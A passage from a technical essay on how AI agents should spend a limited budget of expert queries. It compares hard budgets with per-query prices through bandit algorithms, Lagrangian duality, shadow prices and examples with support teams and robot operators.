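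The greedy method can fail badly if new queries tend to arrive with one kind of case. Efroni and colleagues construct an example with two contexts and two actions, in which a new query becomes available in each round with probability ½. An adversary, an imagined opponent who reacts to events, presents context 1 whenever a new query arrives and context 2 otherwise. The agent spends every query on context 1 and learns nothing about context 2, which makes up half the rounds. If it guesses wrong in half of those rounds and loses 1 each time, it loses T/4 in total. Efroni and colleagues prove that the regret, excluding query costs, can be at least this large whatever bandit algorithm the greedy method uses.

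The same thing happens without a real opponent if contexts arrive at random and a query becomes available only when context 1 appears. For instance, a moderation service might fund one expert check for every message from a paying customer and none for messages from free users. If it uses each check immediately, it never learns how to treat free users' messages, which may be half of the total.

### Asking only where uncertainty is large

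Efroni and colleagues' solution, confidence-budget matching, is to query only when the agent's uncertainty is large relative to the budget. The agent keeps a confidence interval for each option, a range that very probably contains the option's true average. It queries if the width of the interval is at least

$$\alpha_t \sqrt{1/B(t)},$$

where α_t depends on the type of problem. In a plain bandit, α_t is roughly proportional to √A, and the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. The rule then amounts to querying an option only if the agent has queried it fewer than about B(t)/A times.

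With four options and 200 queries released so far, the agent can query each option about 50 times, which keeps the total within the budget. The moderation service would stop checking paying customers' messages once it had used their share, and save the remaining checks for free users. In Efroni and colleagues' example with two contexts, the rule reduces the regret from at least T/4 to order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

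The rule depends only on the budget available so far. An agent that knew the whole future schedule couldn't do much better in the worst case, because the upper and lower bounds for plain bandits are very close.

Confidence-budget matching also works in problems with states, where the agent can choose which steps of an episode to ask about. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sees all H rewards in an episode of H steps. Efroni and colleagues prove that one query per episode is enough to keep worst-case regret, excluding query costs, at the same order as seeing every reward. If most rewards are zero and the agent knows roughly how many are not, it can query even less often.

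### When the queries arrive

When the budget changes over time, the bounds depend mainly on the sum of √(A/B(t)) over all rounds, with each term capped at 1. The table compares schedules by this sum, for ten options, 10,000 rounds and 1,000 queries in total.

| When the 1,000 queries become available | Approximate sum |
|---|---|
| All in the first round | 1,000 |
| 100 at the start of every 1,000 rounds | 1,590 |
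| Steadily, at one every ten rounds | 1,900 |
| All at the start of the last 1,000 rounds | 9,100 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they don't predict the actual regret, but they do indicate that a steady supply of queries is at most about twice as bad as having them all at the start. A late supply is far worse, because the agent can only guess for the first 9,000 rounds and then has few rounds left in which to use the answers. A project that hires its experts near the end therefore gets much less from the same number of hours.

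### The objection that budgets invite waste

In *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Merlis, Efroni and Mannor (2021) criticise hard budgets as wasteful because the agent has no reason to leave a query unused. Confidence-budget matching, which all three had worked on, makes a query in every round if the budget allows it. Yet when a single option is best, the number of queries needed to identify it reliably grows only with the logarithm of T. One of their examples is a doctor who can call patients back for a follow-up examination. Each examination uses medical resources, so the doctor should arrange one only if the result might improve later treatment.

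Their algorithm, BuFALU, also keeps a confidence interval for each option. The leader is the option whose interval has the highest lower end, and the challenger is the one with the highest upper end among the rest. If the challenger's upper end is no higher than the leader's lower end, the leader is almost certainly best, and the agent uses it without querying. Otherwise, the agent considers whichever of the two has the wider interval. It queries that option if the interval's upper end is above the leader's lower end by more than a tolerance, ε(t), and uses the leader without querying if not. The designer can calculate ε(t) from a budget.

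Suppose the leader's interval runs from 0.60 to 0.70, the challenger's runs from 0.40 to 0.65, and the tolerance is 0.01. The challenger could still be better, and its interval is wider, so the agent queries it. If the upper end of the challenger's interval then falls below 0.60, the agent stops querying.

When two options tie for best, their intervals never separate, and the agent keeps querying until the tolerance stops it. Merlis and colleagues prove that, for the usual kinds of reward, any algorithm that learns reliably in every bandit has this problem, because it can't distinguish an exact tie from a very small difference, however many answers it has.

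The main test of BuFALU had only two options, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0, and each algorithm was run once for 100,000 rounds. BuFALU made about 1/150 as many queries as the baselines, which included confidence-budget matching and a greedy method, but its regret, excluding query costs, was four times theirs. Once query costs were included, BuFALU had lower total regret at any cost above 0.0025 per query, or 0.25 per cent of the best option's reward. The rewards had no randomness, so one run was enough, and anyone who knew this could have found the better option by trying each one once. The result is therefore little evidence of how BuFALU would perform with noisy human judgements.

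Merlis and colleagues also ran a noisier test with five options, in which the best options succeeded half the time and the others a quarter of the time. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs of 100,000 rounds each.

| Number of best options | Algorithm | Queries | Regret, excluding query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | BuFALU | 3,471 | 665 |
| One | Confidence-budget matching | 22,737 | 223 |
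| One | Greedy | 100,000 | 248 |
| Two | BuFALU | 38,049 | 168 |
| Two | Confidence-budget matching | 39,218 | 165 |
| Two | Greedy | 100,000 | 179 |

With one best option, BuFALU made about 15 per cent as many queries as confidence-budget matching but had three times the regret. On these averages, it does better overall only if a query costs more than about 0.023, roughly nine times the threshold in the simpler test. With two best options, it saved almost no queries.

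The greedy method queried in every round and still had more regret than confidence-budget matching, so most of its queries were useless. In another test, with two or three options and varying budgets, regret was lowest when the budget was about 8 per cent of the number of rounds, and higher with larger budgets. Merlis and colleagues suggest that the standard confidence intervals are too wide, so an agent with plenty of queries keeps exploring for too long. Surplus answers may therefore make a real algorithm do worse, although an ideal agent could ignore them.

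How much the waste matters depends on what the expert would otherwise be doing. The thresholds of 0.0025 and 0.023 are prices, so the case for BuFALU depends on an unused query being worth something. Saving queries gains nothing if the doctor would otherwise be idle, and the extra regret is then a loss. If the doctor could be treating other patients, saving queries is useful, but the designer needs at least a rough value for c to decide whether the saving justifies the extra regret.

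### Two examples from 2026

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train language models on mathematics problems under a query budget. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program rewards the attempts that match the correct answer. Someone has to supply that answer, and each query is a request for it. A free substitute is the model's most common answer, treated as correct. In their experiments, training on this substitute alone improved the model at first and then made it much worse, because it kept reinforcing the model's mistakes.

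The budget lets training use the correct answer for at most 20 per cent of problems. The formula averages this share over all the rounds of one training run, but the budget is still a hard one because the total for that run can never exceed 20 per cent.

Their method, CARE, sorts each batch of problems with two small classifiers. One estimates whether the model's most common answer is right, and the problems with the most reliable answers go into training without a query. For the remaining problems, the other classifier estimates how much the correct answer would change the training signal. Of these, CARE requests answers to the problems with the largest estimated change, up to the limit, and drops the rest.

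Suppose five of eight attempts at a problem give the answer 12 and three give 15. Without a query, training would favour 12. If the correct answer is 15, a query reverses the signal, so training favours 15. If neither answer is correct, a query only cancels the signal, a change half as large as the reversal on Wang and colleagues' measure.

CARE was tested on three sizes of Qwen3, a family of language models. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on six sets of mathematics problems, and 1.7B means 1.7 billion parameters.

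| Correct answers used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| 20 per cent, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| 20 per cent, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |

Random labelling did no better overall than using no correct answers, so a designer can tell little about a budget's value from its size without also knowing how the agent will choose its queries. The comparison somewhat favours CARE, however, because the random method also trained on the model's own answers to the other 80 per cent of problems, many of them wrong, while CARE dropped the doubtful problems. When Wang and colleagues trained the random method and the other baselines only on the labelled problems, all of them improved, so part of CARE's advantage comes from the problems it leaves out. They also varied the budget on the smallest model, where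 CARE with 40 per cent of the correct answers matched training on all of them.

In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) return to Chaudhari and colleagues' problem of choosing which items in a stored dataset an expert should score. They train a model on the expert's scores to predict the missing rewards, then learn a policy from the completed dataset.

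They prove a bound on how far this policy can fall short of the best one. Part of the bound depends only on the stored data, which labelling can't change. The rest depends on how uncertain the reward predictions are in the states that the best policy would visit. The agent doesn't know the best policy in advance, so their method, SURE, instead scores each unlabelled item by multiplying the uncertainty of its predicted reward by a measure of how easily the agent can get from there to states that currently look valuable. SURE requests a label for the item with the highest score, updates its predictions and policy, and repeats until it has used all B labels.

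Either factor alone can mislead. The most uncertain reward may be in a corner of a maze that no good route passes through, and a state may appear to lead somewhere valuable only because the current predictions are wrong. In four simulated navigation and movement tasks, SURE reached 95 per cent of the return from full labelling with labels for 0.15 to 3.17 per cent of states. The best alternative in each task needed 1.6 to 4.3 times as many labels. In an artificial problem with 48 states, SURE needed 12 labels to reach the same level, and random choice needed 132.

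The percentages are small partly because the datasets are large. The lowest, 0.15 per cent, is for a maze with 4 million recorded steps. If nearly every step has its own state, that is about 6,000 labels, or 3,000 hours of work for an expert who spends half an hour on each. The rewards in these tests came from the simulated tasks, not human experts, so Zhang and colleagues' figures don't include the extra labels a team might need when its experts make mistakes or disagree.

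## When a cost and a limit give the same behaviour

The moderation system with one query left in its budget acts as if each query had a price. It lets today's message pass because the saved query is worth 3 tomorrow, and it would make the same choice if each query cost 3. Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for optimising under a limit, make this link between budgets and prices exact and show which budgets no single price can reproduce.

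### Turning the budget into a price

Take an average budget first. Let R be the total task reward in a run and N the number of queries, and write E_π for the average over runs under policy π. The designer wants the policy with the highest E_π[R] among those with E_π[N] ≤ B. The Lagrangian removes the limit and puts a penalty in its place:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[N] - B\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

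With λ = 2, a policy that averages three queries over the budget loses 6, and one that averages three under it gains 6. Multiplying out the bracket gives

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[N]\big) + \lambda B.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so it can't affect which policy is best. The rest is the cost model's objective with c = λ, so for a fixed λ, maximising the Lagrangian means solving the cost model at that price.

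### Every price solves some budget problem

Let π* be the best policy at cost c, and let π be any policy that queries no more often on average. Because π* is best at that cost,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R] - c\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[N] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - c\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N].$$

Moving the query terms to the right gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \;\ge\; c\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[N] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N]\big) \;\ge\; 0,$$

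so π can't earn more task reward than π*. The policy that is best at cost c is also best among all policies that ask no more often than it does.

This is the main theorem of Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963). The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the reward function or the set of policies, so it covers discrete choices such as whole numbers of labels. Everett calls the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is correct, but he doesn't guarantee that it will find one for every budget.

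When the support team buys labels one at a time at c = 6, its best rule uses 5.7 labels on average and has a gross value of 61.7. By Everett's theorem, no other rule that uses 5.7 labels on average has a higher gross value, so this rule also solves the problem with an average budget of 5.7 labels. But the price determined that budget. A designer who wants a particular budget B has to search for a price at which the best rule uses B labels on average.

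### The shadow price

Let G(B) be the highest expected task reward attainable under an average budget B. If the best policy at price λ uses exactly B queries on average, the same argument gives, for any other budget B′,

$$G(B') \le G(B) + \lambda\,(B' - B).$$

One more query can therefore raise G by at most λ, and one fewer lowers G by at least λ. Where G is smooth, λ is its slope at B, which makes it the shadow price of a query.

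A range of prices gives the same behaviour as a fixed budget when the budget is at a corner of the curve. Five labels is the team's best batch at any price from 5.07 to 6.48 per label, because going from five labels to seven adds 5.07 per label and going from five to none loses 6.48 per label.

The shadow price is zero when the budget doesn't bind, that is, when the agent would stay within it even if queries were free. In the canteen example where one answer settles the matter, a cook with a budget of ten queries has no use for nine of them, so an eleventh is worth nothing. *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) adds this case to Everett's method by requiring the policy to use the budget exactly if the multiplier is positive, but only to stay within it if the multiplier is zero. Charging a positive price when part of the budget is unused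 would discourage the agent from making queries it already has available.

### Three labels, and no price that leads to them

Everett's theorem shows that a query plan that is optimal at a given price per query is also optimal under a fixed budget equal to the number of queries it uses. The converse can fail, because for some budgets no price gives the same behaviour. This happens when the support team orders its labels in one batch and has a budget of three.

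For three labels to be at least as good as none, the price must be at most 18.8/3 = 6.27. For three to be at least as good as five, the two extra labels must cost at least what they add, so the price must be at least (32.4 − 18.8)/2 = 6.80. No price meets both conditions. Brooks and Geoffrion warn that suitable multipliers don't exist for many problems of practical interest.

A graph shows why some batches are not the best choice at any price. If we plot the gross value of each batch against its number of labels and stretch a string over the top of the points, then up to nine labels the string touches the points for zero, five, seven and nine, and the others lie below it. To find the best batch at a given price, we can lower a ruler with that slope from above until it touches a point. It can never touch a point below the string. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* proves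 a similar result for problems made up of yes-or-no choices, where multipliers can produce an optimal solution only if it is a corner of the relevant convex set.

If the budget only has to hold on average, the team can reach any point on the straight line between the values of zero and five labels by randomising between them. For example, ordering five labels with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4 uses three labels on average and has an expected value of 0.6 × 32.4 = 19.4. Under a hard budget of three labels, the most the team can get is 18.8.

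A price per query also gives an upper bound on the task reward attainable under a budget. For any policy within the budget, the penalty subtracted in the Lagrangian is zero or negative, so the policy's task reward can't exceed its Lagrangian. The largest Lagrangian at a given λ is therefore at least as high as the best reward under the budget. For a batch with B = 3, this bound is the team's best net gain at price λ, plus 3λ.

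| Price, λ | Best order | Net gain | Upper bound for B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 labels | 14.6 | 26.6 |
| 5 | 7 labels | 7.6 | 22.6 |
| 6 | 5 labels | 2.4 | 20.4 |
| 6.48 | 0 or 5 labels | 0 | 19.4 |
| 7 | 0 labels | 0 | 21.0 |

The lowest bound is 19.4, at a price of 6.48. The duality gap, which is the difference between this bound and the best reward attainable under the budget, is about 0.6 for the hard budget and zero for the average budget.

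### The worthless first label

No price leads to an order of three because the first label is worth nothing on its own. The value then rises steeply, which leaves the small batches below the straight line from zero labels to five. If each extra label had added less than the one before, every batch size, including three, would have been the best order at some price.

Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, show that the marginal value of information can be zero at the point of no information, even when a person can adjust the action slightly to suit each signal. The adjustment hardly helps because the original action was already the best at the starting belief.

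The argument requires the signal probabilities and the best action to change smoothly as information improves. It can fail for someone who starts exactly undecided between two actions, since the slightest evidence then settles the choice. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition that depends only on how the signals relate to the facts, whatever the decision-maker's preferences.

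Chade and Schlee list consequences that match the support team's behaviour. Demand for information jumps as its price changes, and nobody buys a small quantity. They also construct a case where the value of a sample is convex over its whole range, so each extra observation is worth more than the last. At any price, a buyer then takes either nothing or the largest sample on offer, so every hard budget in between has a duality gap.

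Whitmeyer removes the problem by letting the decision-maker mix experiments. Choosing at random between an experiment that provides a lot of information and one that provides a little gives an amount in between, and its value is the average of theirs. If you plot the value of the best information against its amount, the curve therefore can't fall below the straight line between any two of its points. The support team mixes in the same way when it chooses at random between five labels and none.

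### Why an average budget always has a price

The same mixing argument works for any agent with an average budget. Let π₁ be the best policy for budget B₁ and π₂ the best for B₂. Before each run, the agent follows π₁ with probability μ and π₂ otherwise. Its expected queries are at most μB₁ + (1 − μ)B₂, and its expected reward is μG(B₁) + (1 − μ)G(B₂). The best policy for the combined budget does at least as well, so

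$$G\big(\mu B_1 + (1-\mu)B_2\big) \;\ge\; \mu\,G(B_1) + (1-\mu)\,G(B_2).$$

This inequality means that G is concave. At every budget between zero and T, there is therefore a straight line that touches the curve and never falls below it. The slope of that line is a price at which the lowest upper bound equals the best attainable reward, so the duality gap is zero.

The general theory is that of constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping the averages of others above set levels. A query budget of B fits this form if the state includes the agent's belief and a second reward, −1 for each query, must total at least −B on average.

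Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove the result for an agent that runs forever and discounts later rewards. They work with the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each action in each state. Expected reward and expected queries are both weighted sums of these shares. The set of attainable shares is convex, so a single policy can attain the average of two policies' shares, without choosing between the two at random at the start. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains how to construct this policy. In each state, the agent picks each action with probability equal to that action's share of the discounted time spent in the state.

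The theorem requires bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which is that some policy meets the constraints with room to spare. Slater's condition is easy to meet here, since an agent that never queries stays below any positive budget. Discounting fits a query budget less well. If each round counts for 0.99 of the one before, a query made 100 rounds from now uses up only 0.37 of a unit of budget, though it takes as much of the expert's time as a query made now. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman covers undiscounted totals and also finds no duality gap under appropriate conditions. For a fixed horizon, the coin toss before the run is enough.

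Real agents usually choose from a limited set of policies, such as those a neural network of a certain size can represent, and this can bring back a gap. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is small if the network can closely imitate any policy, but small errors in each state can accumulate over a long run. If the network's action probabilities are off by a total of at most ε in any state, the shares of time are off by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 can grow to 0.1.

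The result also depends on taking averages under a single model of the world. A cautious designer might instead want the budget to hold under the worst of several plausible models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a transition probability lies between a lower and an upper value. The duality gap is zero when the two values are equal but can be positive when they differ, even though the constraint is still an average.

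### The right price can leave the choice open

At a price of 6.48, the support team nets zero whether it orders five labels or none. A program that solves the cost model at this price may return either answer, and neither uses three labels. The price gives the correct value for the budget problem, but the team still has to choose the 0.6.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that this is a common problem. With a single reward, as in the cost model, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Under a budget, sometimes no deterministic policy is optimal, so solving the cost model at the right price is not always enough to solve the budget problem.

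*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages with finitely many states and K constraints, the agent never has to randomise in more than K states. If a query budget is the only constraint, the agent therefore has to randomise in at most one state.

The support team's problem has the same property when it buys labels one at a time with an average budget of three. Under the best rule, the team stops buying and keeps the old method as soon as the −1s outnumber the +1s, and switches once the +1s lead by five. Whenever the lead reaches four, the team switches at once with probability 0.26 and otherwise buys another label. This rule is worth 42.3, and the shadow price is about 8.7 per label. At that price, stopping at four and continuing to five are equally good, so only the budget determines the probability.

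In *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024) prove a version of the result that includes the tie-breaking. In the Pandora's box problem, a searcher pays to open boxes with independent prizes and keeps the best prize found. Each box has an index, which is the guaranteed prize at which opening the box would just break even. If a box costs 1 to open and contains 10 or 0 with equal probability, its index g solves ½(10 − g) = 1, so g = 8. The searcher opens the remaining box with the highest index as long as that index is above the best prize so far.

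When opening costs must stay within a budget on average, the searcher multiplies every cost by λ and follows the same rule. At λ = 2, the index in the example falls to 6, so a searcher who already holds a prize of 7 stops instead of opening the box. Xie and colleagues prove that this policy is optimal for some λ and some rule for breaking ties. The task and the size of the budget determine this λ. When the searcher actually pays for each box, Xie and colleagues instead use λ to convert costs into the same units as prizes, and its value has to come from outside the task.

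In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give an example in which no fixed set of prices works, because of ties. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a corridor between them. If one region earns more credit than the other, the robot has no reason to visit the less valuable one, and if both earn the same, it still has no reason to visit both. The authors therefore keep adjusting the credits while the robot runs, so that it moves between policies and meets the requirements over time. Similarly, a price that alternated between just above and just below 6.48 could bring a series of support projects to an average of three labels each.

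How an agent should break a tie can also depend on where runs start. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses a two-state example. An agent that starts on the left can move right, which earns 1 but uses one unit of a limited resource. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 and restores a unit. If 80 per cent of runs start on the left, the limit lets the agent move in at most a quarter of those runs. If 60 per cent do, it can move in up to two thirds of them. In both cases, moving and staying are equally good at a price of 1 per unit, so only the probability of moving changes.

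Some organisations will not accept any randomness in a policy. The same essay points out that it is hard to justify letting chance decide a customer's experience. However, the best policy without randomness can be far worse than the best policy with it. Even finding out whether a policy without randomness can meet a given set of constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem.

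### A hard budget has a moving price

The coin toss doesn't help if the budget is a hard limit on each run. With a limit of three labels, any run that orders five breaks it, even if the team orders five in only 60 per cent of runs and none in the rest.

A hard budget does still lead to prices, but they change during the run. Rearranging the earlier condition for querying with n rounds and q queries left gives

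$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_{n-1}(b',q)\big] - W_{n-1}(b,q) \;>\; \mathbb{E}\big[W_{n-1}(b',q) - W_{n-1}(b',q-1)\big].$$

The left side is the answer's value if the query used none of the budget. The right side is the expected loss from having one fewer query afterwards. This is the cost model's rule, except that the right side replaces c and varies with the number of rounds left, the agent's belief and the number of queries left.

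Suppose the support team buys labels one at a time under a hard budget of three. At the start, having three labels instead of two is worth 18.8 − 10.4 = 8.4. If the first label is +1, the team has two left, and having two instead of one is worth 22.1. If the first label is −1, even two +1s couldn't persuade the team to switch, so the remaining labels are worth nothing. The first label is +1 with probability 0.38, so the average value is 0.38 × 22.1, which is again 8.4. A price of 8.4 per label is therefore right on average, but after the first label the right price is either 22.1 or zero.

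The price also depends on how many rounds are left. It is zero for an agent with at least as many queries as rounds left, because the agent can query in every remaining round. But an agent with one query and 100 rounds left has to consider whether a better use for the query will come up later.

A fixed price can't reflect these changes. If the team pays about 8.7 per label and breaks ties as above, it buys three labels on average, but it stops after one in some runs and continues well past three in others. Its average value is 42.3, whereas a hard budget of three is worth only 18.8. The duality gap is 23.5 when the team buys labels one at a time, compared with 0.6 for a batch. A budget that only has to hold on average is much more valuable here because the team can use the labels it saves on hopeless methods to examine promising ones more closely.

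The designer could reproduce a hard budget exactly by charging the moving price, but calculating that price requires W, and finding W already solves the budget problem. Fixed prices are still useful for checking an approximate solution, because each one gives an upper bound on the value achievable within the budget. A policy whose value is close to the lowest bound must be close to the best. A policy far below it may be poor, or the duality gap may be large.

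### Why the worst case looks different

These figures are compatible with Efroni and colleagues' finding that an average budget gives no worst-case improvement over a hard one, apart from logarithmic factors. They compare rates, which describe how regret grows as the horizon and the budget change but leave out constant multipliers.

Perfect knowledge of the new method is worth 80 to the support team. Compared with having that knowledge, the team loses 61.2 under a hard budget of three and 37.7 under an average budget of three when it buys labels one at a time. The first loss is about 1.6 times the second, a difference the team would care about. But a constant factor doesn't affect a rate, so the rates would differ only if the ratio kept growing as the problem got larger.

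The theorem also applies only to the hardest bandit for each budget, so it doesn't imply that the choice of budget makes no difference in a particular task.

### One price for many tasks

A single price can divide a pool of experts among many projects. Suppose 100 support teams, each with the same problem as the first, share a hard total of 300 labels and order in batches. If each team gets three labels, their combined value is 100 × 18.8 = 1,880. If a coordinator instead sets a price of 6.48 per label, every team is equally willing to order five labels or none. When the coordinator accepts orders from 60 teams, the experts produce exactly 300 labels without anyone having to randomize, and the combined value rises to 1,944.

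The total rarely divides so evenly, but the remainder makes little difference. With 302 labels, the coordinator can give 59 teams five labels each, one team four and another three. The combined value is then 1,956.2, compared with an upper bound of 1,957.4 from the price. For these 100 teams, the combined value is less than 1.3 below the bound for any pool of 3 to 500 labels. With ten times as many teams and labels, the total shortfall would be no larger, so the loss per team would be at most a tenth as large.

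This is an example of a general result. *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (2014) summarises the underlying Shapley–Folkman theorem as saying, roughly, that averaging many sets with dips and gaps produces a set with smaller ones. *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) reviews bounds on the duality gap that depend on the number of shared limits and how irregular the individual tasks are, but not on the number of tasks. With m shared limits, at most m + 1 tasks need to mix choices, so with one pool of labels at most two do, however many tasks there are. The original proof shows that a good allocation exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

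A common price is more useful when the tasks differ. Suppose 50 of the 100 teams will use their chosen method 2,000 times instead of 1,000, so every batch of labels is worth twice as much to them. Giving each team three labels is now worth 2,820 in total. At a price of 10.14 per label, the teams with 1,000 uses order nothing, and those with 2,000 are equally willing to order five or seven. If 25 of them order five and 25 order seven, they use all 300 labels, and the combined value is 3,748, about a third more. The coordinator doesn't need to know each team's beliefs to get this result, because each team compares the price with its own estimate of what labels are worth.

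Half the teams receive no labels under this arrangement. That is right if only the total matters, but an organisation that owes every team some feedback would have to guarantee each one a minimum number of labels and apply the price only to queries beyond that minimum.

The same approach works when tasks continue over time and need help at unpredictable moments. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) study systems in which a few human operators look after many robots. Each robot does its own tasks and sometimes gets stuck, and an operator can assist it or take over the controls. The number of possible combinations of robot situations grows exponentially with the number of robots, so planning for all of them together soon becomes impractical.

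Dahiya and colleagues instead calculate a Whittle index for each robot, the price at which an operator's help would be just worth having in its current situation. The operators then go to the robots with the highest indices. The method requires that raising the price never makes a robot worth helping if it wasn't already. They derive conditions for this that a designer can check separately for each robot. In their simulations, the method came close to the best possible allocation.

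An operator who is free this minute can't save that minute for later, so the limit applies separately at every step. *Confidence-Budget Matching* left such expiring budgets as an open problem for a single learner, but they are easier to handle with many tasks. *Projection-based Lyapunov method for fully heterogeneous weakly-coupled MDPs* (2025) replaces the limit at each step with a limit on the average over time, and shows that the solution gives an upper bound on the reward any real schedule can achieve, even when all the tasks differ. For identical tasks, *Achieving an $O(1/N)$ Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026) reduces the shortfall to the order of 1/N for N tasks, the same rate as in the support teams' example.

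The tasks may also have hidden states, so each agent has to work from a belief about the state. *Lagrangian Relaxation for Multi-Action Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (2025) shows that moving the shared limit into the objective with a multiplier still splits the problem into one per task and gives an upper bound on the optimal value at every belief.

The split works only if the expert pool is the sole link between the tasks. If a label for one team is also useful to another, a team that considers only its own benefit will request too few labels. Demand must also average out across the tasks. The robots can share operators because they usually get stuck at different times, but a fault that stopped all of them at once would leave most of them waiting, even if the price was right on average.

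## How the size of the cost changes how often the agent asks

Whether a query cost c is high or low depends on its ratio to the reward at stake, which is the amount that better choices could add over all the remaining rounds. At a query cost of 5, for example, the support team should order a batch of seven labels if it will use the chosen method 1,000 times. If it will use the method only 500 times, every batch is worth half as much, and the team should order none.

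### Putting rewards and costs on the same scale

If a designer multiplies both the rewards and c by a positive number k, every policy's score becomes k times what it was, so the best policy is still the best. Switching from pounds to pence, for example, changes nothing. Multiplying only the rewards gives

$$k\,\mathbb{E}[R] - c\,\mathbb{E}[N] = k\Big(\mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{c}{k}\,\mathbb{E}[N]\Big),$$

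so the agent behaves as if the price were c/k. Suppose the canteen starts recording enjoyment as a percentage instead of a share between 0 and 1, but leaves c at 0.5. The cook will then query as if each query cost 0.005 on the old scale.

Scaling rewards during training can change the effective price per query without anyone noticing. Many programs divide rewards by their standard deviation, s, to keep learning stable. Subtracting the price c from the scaled reward is equivalent to charging c × s in the original units. If s rises from 0.5 to 2 during training, the effective price quadruples. The designer can prevent this by also dividing c by s.

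Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) make this kind of correction in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, which studies a related problem where a program pays for an expert's forecast instead of a reward. When they divide the forecasts by s, they divide the fees by s², because their losses are squared errors and dividing an error by 3, for example, divides its square by 9.

Changing the query cost c cannot undo clipping, which cuts off rewards beyond a limit. If the software replaces every reward below −1 with −1, the agent receives the same reward for an action that loses 10 as for one that loses 1, so it has no reason to query the expert to tell them apart.

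When the number of rounds is fixed, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy gains equally. Comparing the query cost c with the average reward can therefore be misleading. If two soups average 0.90 and 0.89, the cook has little to gain from asking, even though both are popular.

A longer horizon makes the agent ask more often, as a lower cost does. Krueger and colleagues' rule for environments with states sets the number of queries in proportion to E/c, where E is the number of episodes and c is the cost per query, so doubling E has the same effect as halving c. This equivalence is exact for the support team, whose trial replies don't count towards the 1,000 uses, but only approximate when each query also takes up a round. If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per round, a lasting improvement of Δ per round is worth Δ/(1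 − γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies that value by ten, which has much the same effect as cutting c to a tenth.

### From free answers to answers not worth buying

At c = 0, the problem is an ordinary bandit. When c is much larger than the gaps between options, choosing a worse option adds relatively little to the cost of a query. Suppose lentil soup is worse than tomato by 0.2. At c = 0.01, a query about tomato costs 0.01 and a query about lentil costs 0.21, including the lost enjoyment. At c = 5, the two cost 5 and 5.2, so the cook should ask about whichever soup will give the more informative answer. Apart from the query costs, nearly all the regret then comes from the final choice. Krueger and colleagues point out that this is close to best-arm identification, where only the quality of the final choice counts.

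An algorithm that works well at one extreme of price can do poorly at the other. An ordinary bandit algorithm keeps its losses low by rarely trying options that look bad, so it gathers little evidence about them and its final choice is less reliable. At moderate prices, an algorithm has to balance low losses against a reliable final choice.

If the price is higher still, the agent may do best never to query and to choose the option favoured by its prior, the beliefs it starts with. This is the support team's best choice when the labels in a batch cost more than 6.48 each.

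Even a small fixed price per query makes worst-case regret grow faster over a very long horizon. Krueger and colleagues use partial monitoring, a general theory of learning from incomplete feedback, to show that this regret, including query costs, grows in proportion to T^(2/3) when c is positive, compared with √T in an ordinary bandit. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies T^(2/3) by about 22 and √T by 10.

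### When the options may be very close

The power of 2/3 comes from balancing two expenses. With B queries, the worst-case loss of task reward grows like T√(A/B), as Efroni and colleagues' budget bound established. Let κ be a constant that depends on the algorithm. A designer who pays c per query then wants to minimise

$$\kappa T\sqrt{A/B} + cB.$$

The first term falls as B rises, and the second grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives

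$$c = \frac{\kappa T\sqrt{A}}{2\,B^{3/2}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad B^* = \left(\frac{\kappa T\sqrt{A}}{2c}\right)^{2/3}.$$

At this value, the lost task reward is twice the spending on queries, so the total is 3cB*. The table shows results for κ = 1, two options and 10,000 rounds.

| Query cost, c | Queries, B* | Spent on queries | Task reward lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,710 | 171 | 342 | 513 |
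| 1 | 368 | 368 | 737 | 1,105 |
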